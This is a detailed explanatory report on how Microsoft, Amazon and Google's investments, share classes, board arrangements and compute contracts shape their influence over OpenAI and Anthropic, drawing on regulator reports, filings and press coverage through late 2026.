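# What control Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold over OpenAI and Anthropic

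## The investors, the laboratories and the documents that show their rights

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their data centres. They are also the main corporate investors in two laboratories that develop the most capable AI models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since 2023. Each investor supplies its laboratory with computing power, sells the laboratory's models to its own customers, and competes with the laboratory by building its own AI products.

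OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit in San Francisco and created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, four months before Microsoft's first investment. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Both laboratories are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI is still private, but Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering price was $83, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

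Microsoft and Amazon have recently moved to back both laboratories. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune, and bought more shares when Anthropic listed. In February 2026, Amazon announced a plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). How much control these investments give depends on contracts that are mostly private.

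### Why the money returns to the investor

Training and running a large model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres, networks, cooling and electricity they need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His remarks appear in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A young company cannot pay such sums out of sales. A cloud provider has the cash and the chips, and it wants large customers for its data centres and a share in the laboratory's growth.

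The investor and the laboratory sign an investment and a purchase commitment together. Under the commitment, the laboratory must pay a fixed sum for the investor's cloud services, whether or not it uses them. The FTC staff found that laboratories had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud, and called this "circular spending".

Suppose a provider invests $10 billion in cash, the laboratory promises to buy $8 billion of cloud services, and those services cost the provider $5 billion to supply. Once the provider has received the $8 billion and spent the $5 billion, it is $7 billion out of pocket and holds shares it bought for $10 billion. If the laboratory fails after spending the money, the provider loses $7 billion instead of $10 billion. The laboratory gets $8 billion of cloud services and has $2 billion left for salaries and everything else. In exchange, it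 gives up shares and the freedom to spend that $8 billion with another supplier.

OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that it had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI was then below $14 billion, so most of the money has to come from OpenAI's customers and other investors rather than from Microsoft. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Foley reported that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders.

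### Where control comes from, and what it allows

The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spent more than a year examining Microsoft's hold over OpenAI. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) covers three main sources of influence: investment and corporate governance, the supply of compute, and rights to the laboratory's intellectual property and its commercial use. These categories also fit Amazon and Google, but informal dependence, which the CMA considered under the other headings, needs a category of its own.

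Ownership and governance cover shares, votes, board seats and vetoes. An investor's stake may not take the form of shares at first, because it may hold convertible notes, which are loans it can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At the higher price, $1 million of notes becomes about 198,000 shares, worth some $16 million at the listing price of $83. Until the investor converts its notes, it is a creditor and has no shareholder's vote on them, however large its economic interest.

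Because compute is scarce, a provider that supplies most of a laboratory's chips can affect how fast the laboratory trains its next model and how many customers it can serve. An exclusivity clause stops the laboratory from using other providers. Licences determine who may run a model, build products on it or sell access to it, and whose consent the laboratory needs before it makes its own deals.

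A laboratory can depend on its investors even where no contract clause gives them control. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a copy of the confidential filing, reports that Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". A laboratory in that position may hesitate to offend a partner, whatever the contract permits.

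None of this yet settles whether an investor can direct a laboratory, block it or use its models. Directing a laboratory means deciding what it does, such as which model it trains, who runs it and when it releases a product. Blocking means stopping the laboratory from doing something it has chosen to do, by vetoing it, refusing consent or refusing to supply computing capacity. Using means that the investor runs the laboratory's model itself, for its own purposes.

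Under UK merger law, an investor that can veto proposals may have "material influence" over a company's policy, but "de facto control" requires, in the CMA's words, "the ability to determine a company's policy". Both tests concern who shapes the company's conduct, which is separate from who can use its models. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run and retrain the model without help from the laboratory that made it.

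In March 2025, when the CMA decided its case, Microsoft held some of these powers over OpenAI but not others. Microsoft could not appoint any OpenAI directors, and OpenAI chose which models to develop, so Microsoft had no formal means of directing it. Microsoft could block OpenAI in some matters, because OpenAI had to use Azure to sell access to its models through an application programming interface (API, a connection through which other companies' software calls a model). Microsoft also held a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and seven months later the two companies confirmed that Microsoft's rights extended to model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning models. The licence gives legal permission, but Microsoft's engineers can copy a given set of weights only if they have access to the servers that hold them.

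### The agreements by date

Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly rewritten their terms, while Amazon and Google have mostly added new investments to old ones. The table lists the main steps. Its entry for Google's 2025 investment comes from NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

| Date | Parties | Main content | Later history | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
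| July 2019 | Microsoft–OpenAI | $1 billion investment; first development and partnership agreements | Replaced in March 2021 | CMA |
| March 2021 | Microsoft–OpenAI | Further investment, sum redacted; both agreements restated | Replaced in January 2023 | CMA |
| January 2023 | Microsoft–OpenAI | $10 billion; exclusive cloud supply and exclusive licence, with a term to 2030 | Changed in stages from January 2025 | CMA |
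| 21 January 2025 | Microsoft–OpenAI | Right of first refusal replaces exclusivity for new compute, except for API work | Right of first refusal ended in October 2025 | CMA |
| 28 October 2025 | Microsoft–OpenAI | New agreement as OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation; licence extended to 2032 | Amended in April 2026 | OpenAI |
| 27 April 2026 | Microsoft–OpenAI | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI may sell through any cloud; AGI clause dropped | Latest announced amendment | Foley |
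| 2023 | Google–Anthropic | $550 million, then up to $2 billion | Further investments followed | FTC |
| 2023 and 2024 | Amazon–Anthropic | $4 billion in each year, in convertible notes | Partly converted at the listing | Infobae |
| Early 2025 | Google–Anthropic | A further $1 billion | Further investments followed | NDTV Profit |
| April 2026 | Google–Anthropic | Up to $40 billion: $10 billion at once, $30 billion on milestones | Google bought $10 billion more at the listing | Nolan, Infobae |
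| 2026 | Amazon–Anthropic | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion later | Later sum still a commitment | Infobae |
| 19 November 2026 | Amazon and Google–Anthropic | Anthropic lists at $83; both investors take non-voting stock | Some notes remain unconverted | WGCU, Infobae |

The AGI clause made Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most work as well as people can. A right of first refusal is the right to be offered a contract before anyone else may take it.

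Infobae dates Google's $10 billion investment to 2024, while Nolan gives April 2026, the date in the table. Nolan's date is the better one, because NDTV Profit's coverage of the autumn 2025 earnings season put Google's total investment to that point at roughly $3 billion.

### What a reader can check

Company announcements are the easiest documents to find but the most selective, because the companies write them and describe the contract without reproducing it. A copy in an official filing contains no more detail. Microsoft (2025) attached the October 2025 announcement to a Form 8-K, the form US listed companies use to report major events, and the attachment is the blog post. Under the announced terms, Microsoft's rights over post-AGI models are subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", and OpenAI may release the weights of models that meet "requisite capability criteria". The announcement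 defines neither phrase, so readers cannot tell where these limits lie.

Annual and quarterly reports have a different weakness, because accounting rules are about value and an investor can report what a stake is worth while omitting most of the rights attached to it. In autumn 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $10.7 billion of gains on equity securities, in part from an unnamed "private company". People familiar with the matter told reporters that the company was Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit. Amazon has disclosed more. One of its quarterly reports for 2026 lists $8.0 billion of notes, an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, and a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers compute on schedule, according to a summary by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Before Anthropic published its own accounts, the investors' filings were often the best source on what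 Anthropic had agreed to.

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on 1 June 2026. In the United States it is filed on Form S-1. FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* dates the public filing to 26 October, and amendments followed in November. The newsletter writer thezvi found many of the financial figures still blank in the October version. Amazon's and Google's holdings after the listing became clear only in an amendment filed two days before trading began. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* noted that even then Anthropic did not name investors with less than 5 percent unless they were selling shares, so the filing is far more informative about Amazon and Google than about Microsoft's smaller holding.

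Numbers from the prospectus need a date and a definition. Reuters, working from the confidential draft, put Anthropic's long-term commitments in early 2026 at more than $417 billion. thezvi counted roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in the October version. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives a November figure of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases together. All of these totals may be correct, because they cover different dates and different categories of spending.

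Regulators can compel companies to hand over contracts and internal messages, so their reports are the strongest evidence available on how the relationships work in practice. However, the published reports are redacted. At the companies' request, the CMA replaced confidential passages with empty brackets, which sometimes hide the most important detail. For example, the CMA wrote that Microsoft "does however enjoy a right" but removed the description of that right. It also removed the names of all "five critical inputs" from OpenAI's account of Microsoft's position over them.

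Some of the missing investment amounts can be filled in from other sources, but missing contract clauses cannot be worked out by arithmetic. The amount Microsoft invested in March 2021 is blank, but the CMA gave a total of $13 billion for the agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023, and listed $1 billion for 2019 and $10 billion for 2023. That leaves about $2 billion for 2021. The amount invested in October 2024 is also blank, but the FTC staff cited press reports of $750 million.

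The FTC staff also concealed details by merging or anonymising what the five companies had told them, and cautioned that a given term may not apply to every partnership. Their finding that some agreements allow influence "through board seats and consultation rights" does not by itself show which investor had which right. The information the companies supplied stops at September 2024.

Court exhibits are the least filtered source. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. The case, Musk v. OpenAI, has made private emails and messages public, which can show what executives wanted and feared at the time. But lawyers choose exhibits to support their case, and parties can ask the judge to seal the rest. Even if an email shows that an executive hoped for leverage over a partner, only the contract can establish what rights the company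 has.

### Why old terms stay in circulation

A press summary of the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement may have been accurate when it was written but outdated by the time later writers copied it. Each amendment changes only some terms, and the companies announce the changes without publishing a full, updated contract, so readers have to piece together the current terms from several announcements.

Microsoft's licence is the easiest of these rights to misreport, because only some of its terms have changed. In October 2025 Microsoft had exclusive rights until AGI, and a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The April 2026 amendment kept the 2032 date but removed the exclusivity, so a report that still calls the licence exclusive is out of date even if it gives the right year. The terms of OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft have also changed. They now run through 2030 under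 a total cap, instead of ending once an expert panel verifies AGI.

Official documents also go out of date. The CMA's full decision, published in April 2025, describes Microsoft's right of first refusal over new compute. That right ended six months later, but the decision remains online unchanged. Between the October agreement and its amendment, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that OpenAI's new funding and partnerships did not change their terms. The statement went out of date in April 2026 but is also still on Microsoft's website.

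The most common mistake about Amazon's and Google's investments is to confuse money promised with money paid. Google's "up to $40 billion" of April 2026 was $10 billion at once and $30 billion that depended on milestones, but headlines can easily give the impression that the whole sum has already been invested. Percentages also go out of date. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, and that share falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares to other investors.

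## Shares, votes and board seats

Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon's 14.7 percent of Anthropic can't be compared directly because they come from different share counts, and neither investor can elect a director with its stake. How much power a percentage gives depends on which shares it counts, what votes the investor's class of shares carries, and who elects the board. The board usually matters most because it hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest contracts, while shareholders vote on a few matters, such as mergers and changes to the company's charter.

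The simplest count of a company's shares includes only those that exist now. An "as-converted" count also treats convertible notes and preferred stock (shares with a prior claim on the company's money) as if their holders had already exchanged them for ordinary shares. A "fully diluted" count adds shares that employees and others may receive later. Each addition increases the total, so two articles can correctly report the same holding as 15 percent and 11 percent.

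### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Until October 2025, Microsoft's investment gave it a claim on the profits of OpenAI's for-profit arm rather than ordinary shares. When that arm became a public benefit corporation, the claim became a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. The two companies calculated the stake on an as-converted, diluted basis that included employees, other investors and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit from which the company grew. They said Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent without OpenAI's latest funding rounds.

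OpenAI has issued new shares since then, which reduces Microsoft's percentage. OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 was $500 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). If Amazon had invested its full planned $50 billion at that valuation, OpenAI would have been worth $550 billion afterwards. Amazon would have held about 9 percent, and Microsoft's 27 percent would have fallen to about 24.5 percent. A higher valuation would reduce Microsoft's share less, but other new investors reduce it further. Microsoft's share in late 2026 is therefore probably in the low or middle twenties, though OpenAI is private and does not have to publish the exact number.

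The OpenAI Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI's board and can replace them at any time. This power does not come from its stake, which was about 26 percent after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's. The Foundation has no shareholders, so an investor cannot gain a say in board appointments by buying more shares in OpenAI.

This arrangement could change, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the restructuring on conditions that they could agree to revise. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes to the October 2025 agreement.

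Investor vetoes are harder to confirm than board appointments. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for the 2025 restructuring, so Microsoft's earlier contracts must have let it block at least one fundamental change. The CMA redacted its description of other rights. The October 2025 announcement gives Microsoft's percentage stake but no voting terms. Delaware law normally gives shareholders a vote on mergers and charter changes, though a charter can withhold many of those votes from a class of shares. With full voting rights, a holder of 27 percent could by itself block a decision that needs a three-quarters majority, but not one that needs a simple majority. The percentage alone does not show whether Microsoft has a veto today, because that also depends on the charter's voting thresholds and class rights.

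The CMA found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements entitled Microsoft to appoint an OpenAI director, but that Microsoft never used the right. The 2023 agreements did not include this right, even though Microsoft's investment grew.

In December 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board. Weeks earlier, the board had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. The observer could attend meetings and see confidential papers, and so would have learned of OpenAI's plans before they became public and could have told the directors what Microsoft thought of them. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made good progress.

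### Observers and the law on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law of 1914, bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Someone in both positions could pass one company's plans to the other, or help the two avoid competing. A claimant does not have to prove that either happened, because holding both positions is itself the violation. The Act exempts small overlaps, such as when the competing products bring in less than 2 percent of one company's sales.

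A Microsoft executive who joined OpenAI's board would be an officer of one company and a director of the other. Holding both positions is unlawful if the companies compete and no exemption applies, regardless of the executive's conduct. The US competition agencies also hold that a company can break the rule by sending different people to represent it on the boards of two competitors.

The Act names directors and officers but not observers, so a literal reading would let a company avoid the ban by replacing its director with a non-voting observer. But an observer hears the same discussions as a director and can pass the same information to a competitor. In January 2025 the FTC and the Department of Justice argued, in a statement filed in Musk v. OpenAI, that companies cannot use observers to escape the ban. Musk had complained about Microsoft's former observer, and about the years when the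 investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies added that a resignation does not automatically end such a claim. Their interpretation does not bind the courts, but it makes an observer seat a legal risk for any investor that competes with the company it backs.

Microsoft's annual report listed OpenAI among its competitors in July 2024, the same month Microsoft gave up the seat. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. An observer from any of them on Anthropic's board would raise the same question. Section 8 does not restrict shareholdings, so an investor can own a large stake without breaching it. Other parts of competition law cover share purchases.

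### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, as NDTV Profit found in the registration statement. Court documents that the New York Times obtained put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14 percent in March 2025, and the newspaper reported that Google had no votes, board seat or observer.

Amazon and Google received Class N stock in Anthropic's November 2026 listing. Anthropic designed this class mainly for strategic business partners. A Class N share has the same claim on the company's value as the Class A shares sold to the public, but it carries no vote on general matters. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, the amended filing of 17 November put Amazon's stake at 14.7 percent of Anthropic's total stock and Google's at 13.7 percent. Amazon would have 23.8 percent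 if it converted all its notes.

Google's stake in Anthropic includes newly bought shares as well as converted notes. A March 2026 agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the offering price, and Google bought the full amount. Asianet Newsable reported that Google's stake rose from about 12.6 percent to 13.7 percent. Google's total commitment to Anthropic did not grow by the same $10 billion, because each dollar spent on this stock reduced the amount it could later put into new convertible notes.

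Other reports give lower percentages. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at close to 11 percent and that of Google's parent Alphabet at nearly 10 percent, on a fully diluted basis. The percentages differ between reports because they are based on different share totals. Amazon has 1.92 billion Class N shares and Google has 1.79 billion, and dividing either holding by a reported percentage gives the total used to calculate it.

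| Shares counted | Approximate total | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in existence after the listing | 13.1 billion | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| The same, if Amazon converted all its notes | 14.6 billion | 23.8% | 12.2% |
| Fully diluted | 18 billion | close to 11% | nearly 10% |

The last row includes Amazon's unconverted notes in the total but not in Amazon's own holding. If both figures included the notes, Amazon's 3.48 billion shares would be about 19 percent of the diluted company.

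The percentages in the first two rows date from before the final pricing, when Anthropic planned to issue 801.3 million new shares. It sold 956.4 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). The larger offering lowers both investors' stakes by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

Infobae gives Amazon's ownership cap as 12 percent and Google's as 14.99 percent. Google is below its cap on every count in the table. Amazon's 14.7 percent is above its cap but may not breach it. Clubic, citing Bloomberg, reported that the cap applies to the conversion of notes and that Amazon has promised to keep to it. Amazon therefore left part of its notes unconverted.

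That does not fully explain how Amazon reached 14.7 percent. The cap probably uses a larger share count. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 12 percent of 16 billion, which is more than the number of existing shares but less than the fully diluted total. The existing shares plus the shares that all investors' unconverted notes could become may total about 16 billion. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and only the definition in Amazon's notes could confirm it.

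Amazon could apparently have waived its cap, since the filing states that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the limit. The cap limits Amazon's shareholding but not its financial interest, because the unconverted notes gain value as Anthropic's share price rises. By early December 2026 Amazon's shares and notes were together worth $386 billion, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026). The share class limits Amazon's influence more than the cap does, because Amazon would still have no general vote if it waived the cap and took more Class N stock.

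### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders control general shareholder votes through Founder LLC, a company set up for the purpose. Founder LLC owns the only Class F share, which has no financial value but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole. When Anthropic issues more Class A stock, the Class F share gains enough votes to keep that percentage, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explained from the final prospectus. If Class A holders have 7.4 billion votes in total, the Class F share has about 7.43 billion.

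The seven founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, each have one vote inside Founder LLC. A majority normally decides how the LLC casts its Class F vote, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F vote is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, provided that enough Class A holders took part.

The founders also have their own Class A stock. Figures in Financial Express add up to about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September 2026, including options and stock awards. These shares could give the founders roughly another tenth of the general vote, and each founder may vote them differently from Founder LLC.

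The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside Anthropic, holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove the directors who fill most of the board's seats. General shareholders, including Founder LLC, elect the rest, so a majority of the general vote does not secure a majority of the board. If the founders vote together, they can decide all of the general shareholders' seats even if every other shareholder opposes them.

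Anthropic designed the Trust to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs it. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that Trust-appointed directors have formed a majority of the board only since April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined.

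The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, directly or set the company's strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust's power comes from choosing directors. The trustees could replace directors who supported Amodei, and the new directors could then dismiss him. This power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and exempts it from needing a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee.

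Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Amazon and Google could not supply that majority, however much of the company they owned, because they held no voting shares. Some observers still feared that the two companies could remove the Trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust's designers presented the stockholders' power as a safeguard for investors and said that the required majority would grow over time. In June 2026 Fortune still described the investors' power to end the Trust as a key difference from OpenAI.

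thezvi concluded from the October version of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Other employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which have no financial value. thezvi wrote that employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Amazon and Google have no part in this process either.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Founder LLC loses its power and Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The Trust would keep its right to elect most directors, while Class A holders would elect the rest and decide general matters. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of it in any one year.

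### What the investors' shares would be worth in votes

Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 33.9 percent of Class N, so Class N has about 5.66 billion shares. Subtracting these from the 13.06 billion shares in existence leaves 7.40 billion Class A shares. If only Amazon and Google exchanged their non-voting stock for ordinary Class A stock, they would add 3.71 billion votes, bringing the Class A total to 11.11 billion.

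The two investors would then have 33.4 percent of the Class A votes. Class A has only 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the Class F share has the rest, so the two investors would have 16.7 percent of the general vote.

| Share of the general vote | Amazon | Google | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With their actual Class N stock | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| If their shares were Class A | 8.6% | 8.0% | 16.7% |
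| If Amazon had also converted all its notes | 13.7% | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| If their shares were Class A and the Class F share had ended | 17.3% | 16.1% | 33.4% |

The figures use the share numbers in the November filing, and one row does not add up exactly because of rounding. While the founders agree with one another, 16.7 percent of the votes would not let Amazon and Google win or block an ordinary vote. Their votes would count for much more if the founders were deadlocked, because the Class F share would then follow the Class A result, and the two investors would cast a third of the Class A votes. They would have the same weight once the founders had left and the Class F share had ended. Holding non-voting stock therefore deprives Amazon and Google of little influence today, but it prevents them from gaining more later.

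Class N stock votes where the law requires it. Delaware law generally lets a class of shares vote separately on a charter change that would harm the rights of that class, even if the class has no ordinary vote. Amazon and Google together own 65.5 percent of Class N, so they could jointly defeat such a change. This power could protect the value of their shares or the right to convert them on sale, but it would not let them choose a director or stop a model release.

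Class N stock generally becomes voting Class A stock when Amazon or Google sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but not when either company moves it to a subsidiary. If Amazon sold all 1.92 billion of its current shares, the buyers would have about a fifth of the Class A votes and 10 percent of the general vote. The founders would keep 50.1 percent, and the other Class A holders would lose influence. An investor without votes can therefore create a large voting shareholder by selling its stock to a single buyer, though it can't use those votes itself.

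Amazon cannot yet sell much of its holding. Its agreement with the banks that managed the offering barred it from selling any shares for 27 days after the pricing on 18 November, according to Protos. Amazon can then sell 1.8 percent of its holding, and the last restrictions can run for up to 365 days.

### Investors with stakes in both laboratories

Microsoft and Amazon now each have an interest in both laboratories. In exchange for Microsoft's first investment, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. At the listing, Microsoft was one of seven companies that together bought $26 billion of shares. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, which left $6 billion for the other five, so Microsoft's purchase gave it at most about half a percent of Anthropic. The prospectus names Amazon and Google as the only outside investors with more than 5 percent, so Microsoft's total stake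 is below that level.

These new stakes are much smaller than the original ones. If Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, it gains about $250 million when OpenAI's value rises by $1 billion, but less than $50 million when Anthropic's does. Amazon has 14.7 percent of Anthropic, and more through its notes. It would have at most about 9 percent of OpenAI if it completed its $50 billion investment at the October 2025 valuation or higher. Each company would still gain more from the success of the laboratory it backed first, but would now lose less if the other laboratory pulled ahead.

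Neither Microsoft nor Amazon can use its second stake to elect directors, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's board, and the Trust and the founders choose Anthropic's. If either investor obtained seats on both boards, section 8 would apply to the link between OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly. On the agencies' reading, it would still apply if the investor used a different representative at each company, or observers instead of directors.

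## Contracts for computing power

Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, and Microsoft cannot appoint anyone to OpenAI's board, but all three run data centres that the laboratories depend on. A compute supplier decides which customer gets the next servers and what extra capacity will cost, which gives it power that a shareholder without a vote lacks. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if its outside compute were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

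A supplier's leverage over a laboratory depends on how much of the laboratory's compute it provides, how long moving elsewhere would take, what leaving would cost, and who decides when new capacity is ready. A supplier that provides nine-tenths of a laboratory's compute can stop it from training new models, while one that provides a tenth can slow it down.

Anthropic does not publish how much of its computing power comes from each supplier, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* noted, so outsiders can only estimate the shares. The best available substitute is how much money it has promised each one, but a ten-year promise shows little about which servers are running today.

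A laboratory that lost a large supplier would probably wait about 12 to 18 months for a full replacement, since that is how far ahead Anthropic buys capacity. It could rent short-term capacity in the meantime, but Anthropic told investors that this usually costs more per unit. Anthropic also said that its customers consistently want more compute than it has, so it has no idle servers to absorb a loss.

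### OpenAI's move away from a single supplier

Until January 2025, Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to get computing power from anyone else, even if Microsoft built too few data centres to meet its needs. The UK authority later examined this dependence as a possible source of influence.

On 21 January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to provide new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then buy capacity from another supplier, such as Oracle, only if Microsoft declined to provide it. Such a right gives its holder some leverage even if it is never used. Microsoft could learn what OpenAI planned to buy, and a competing supplier might not bother to prepare an expensive bid that Microsoft could match. But Microsoft could keep a competitor out only by supplying the capacity itself.

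That weakness mattered at once, because OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate on the same day. CNA describes Stargate as a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expected to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft approved OpenAI's plan to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. Under this approval, the Stargate waiver, OpenAI did not have to offer Microsoft each project first, and Microsoft did not have to choose between paying for each one and refusing it. But OpenAI still needed the permission, so at the start of 2025 Microsoft had real power to block OpenAI's plans for computing power.

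In the agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft can therefore no longer decide who else supplies OpenAI. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) says that Microsoft gave up exclusive control of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure in this deal, but its exclusivity over new compute had already ended nine months earlier.

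The October announcement does not give the period over which OpenAI must spend the $250 billion, or the consequences of spending less. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins. Microsoft did not separate Azure sales from its share of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, $40 billion a year, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend $250 billion, even if every dollar counted towards the commitment. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September for past transactions.

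24matins reported that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27 percent in October 2025 to 24 percent in September 2026. New investors dilute that stake without reducing OpenAI's commitment to buy computing power from Microsoft, so the contract may tie OpenAI to Microsoft for longer than the shares do.

Since April 2026, Microsoft has been OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". The term does not guarantee Microsoft a fixed percentage of OpenAI's compute or restore its right of first refusal, so OpenAI can sign with another supplier without asking Microsoft. For compute, the phrase probably just describes the relationship, and the obligation comes from the $250 billion commitment. The April amendment also ended Azure's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, which is a separate matter from where OpenAI buys its own capacity.

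OpenAI's other suppliers include Amazon, Oracle, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* gives $38 billion for the contract with AWS, Amazon's cloud, and a reported $300 billion for Oracle's part in Stargate. It places both deals after April 2026, but they date from 2025, when the Stargate waiver and then the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal had already allowed OpenAI to buy from other suppliers. The AWS figure predates Amazon's plan to invest in OpenAI, so OpenAI may now be buying more from Amazon than that.

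Microsoft's $250 billion contract makes up about 43 percent of the $588 billion in these three contracts. The true share could be higher or lower, because the contracts run for different periods and the total leaves out Google Cloud, CoreWeave and OpenAI's earlier Azure purchases. Even so, Microsoft, once the only permitted supplier, is now one of several.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

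Anthropic started with a looser tie to one provider. When Amazon first invested in September 2023, Anthropic agreed to run its models mainly on AWS and to buy thousands of Amazon's chips for training, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*. Anthropic could still use Google, which was already an investor. In October 2025, according to Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*, Anthropic agreed to a deal with Google worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

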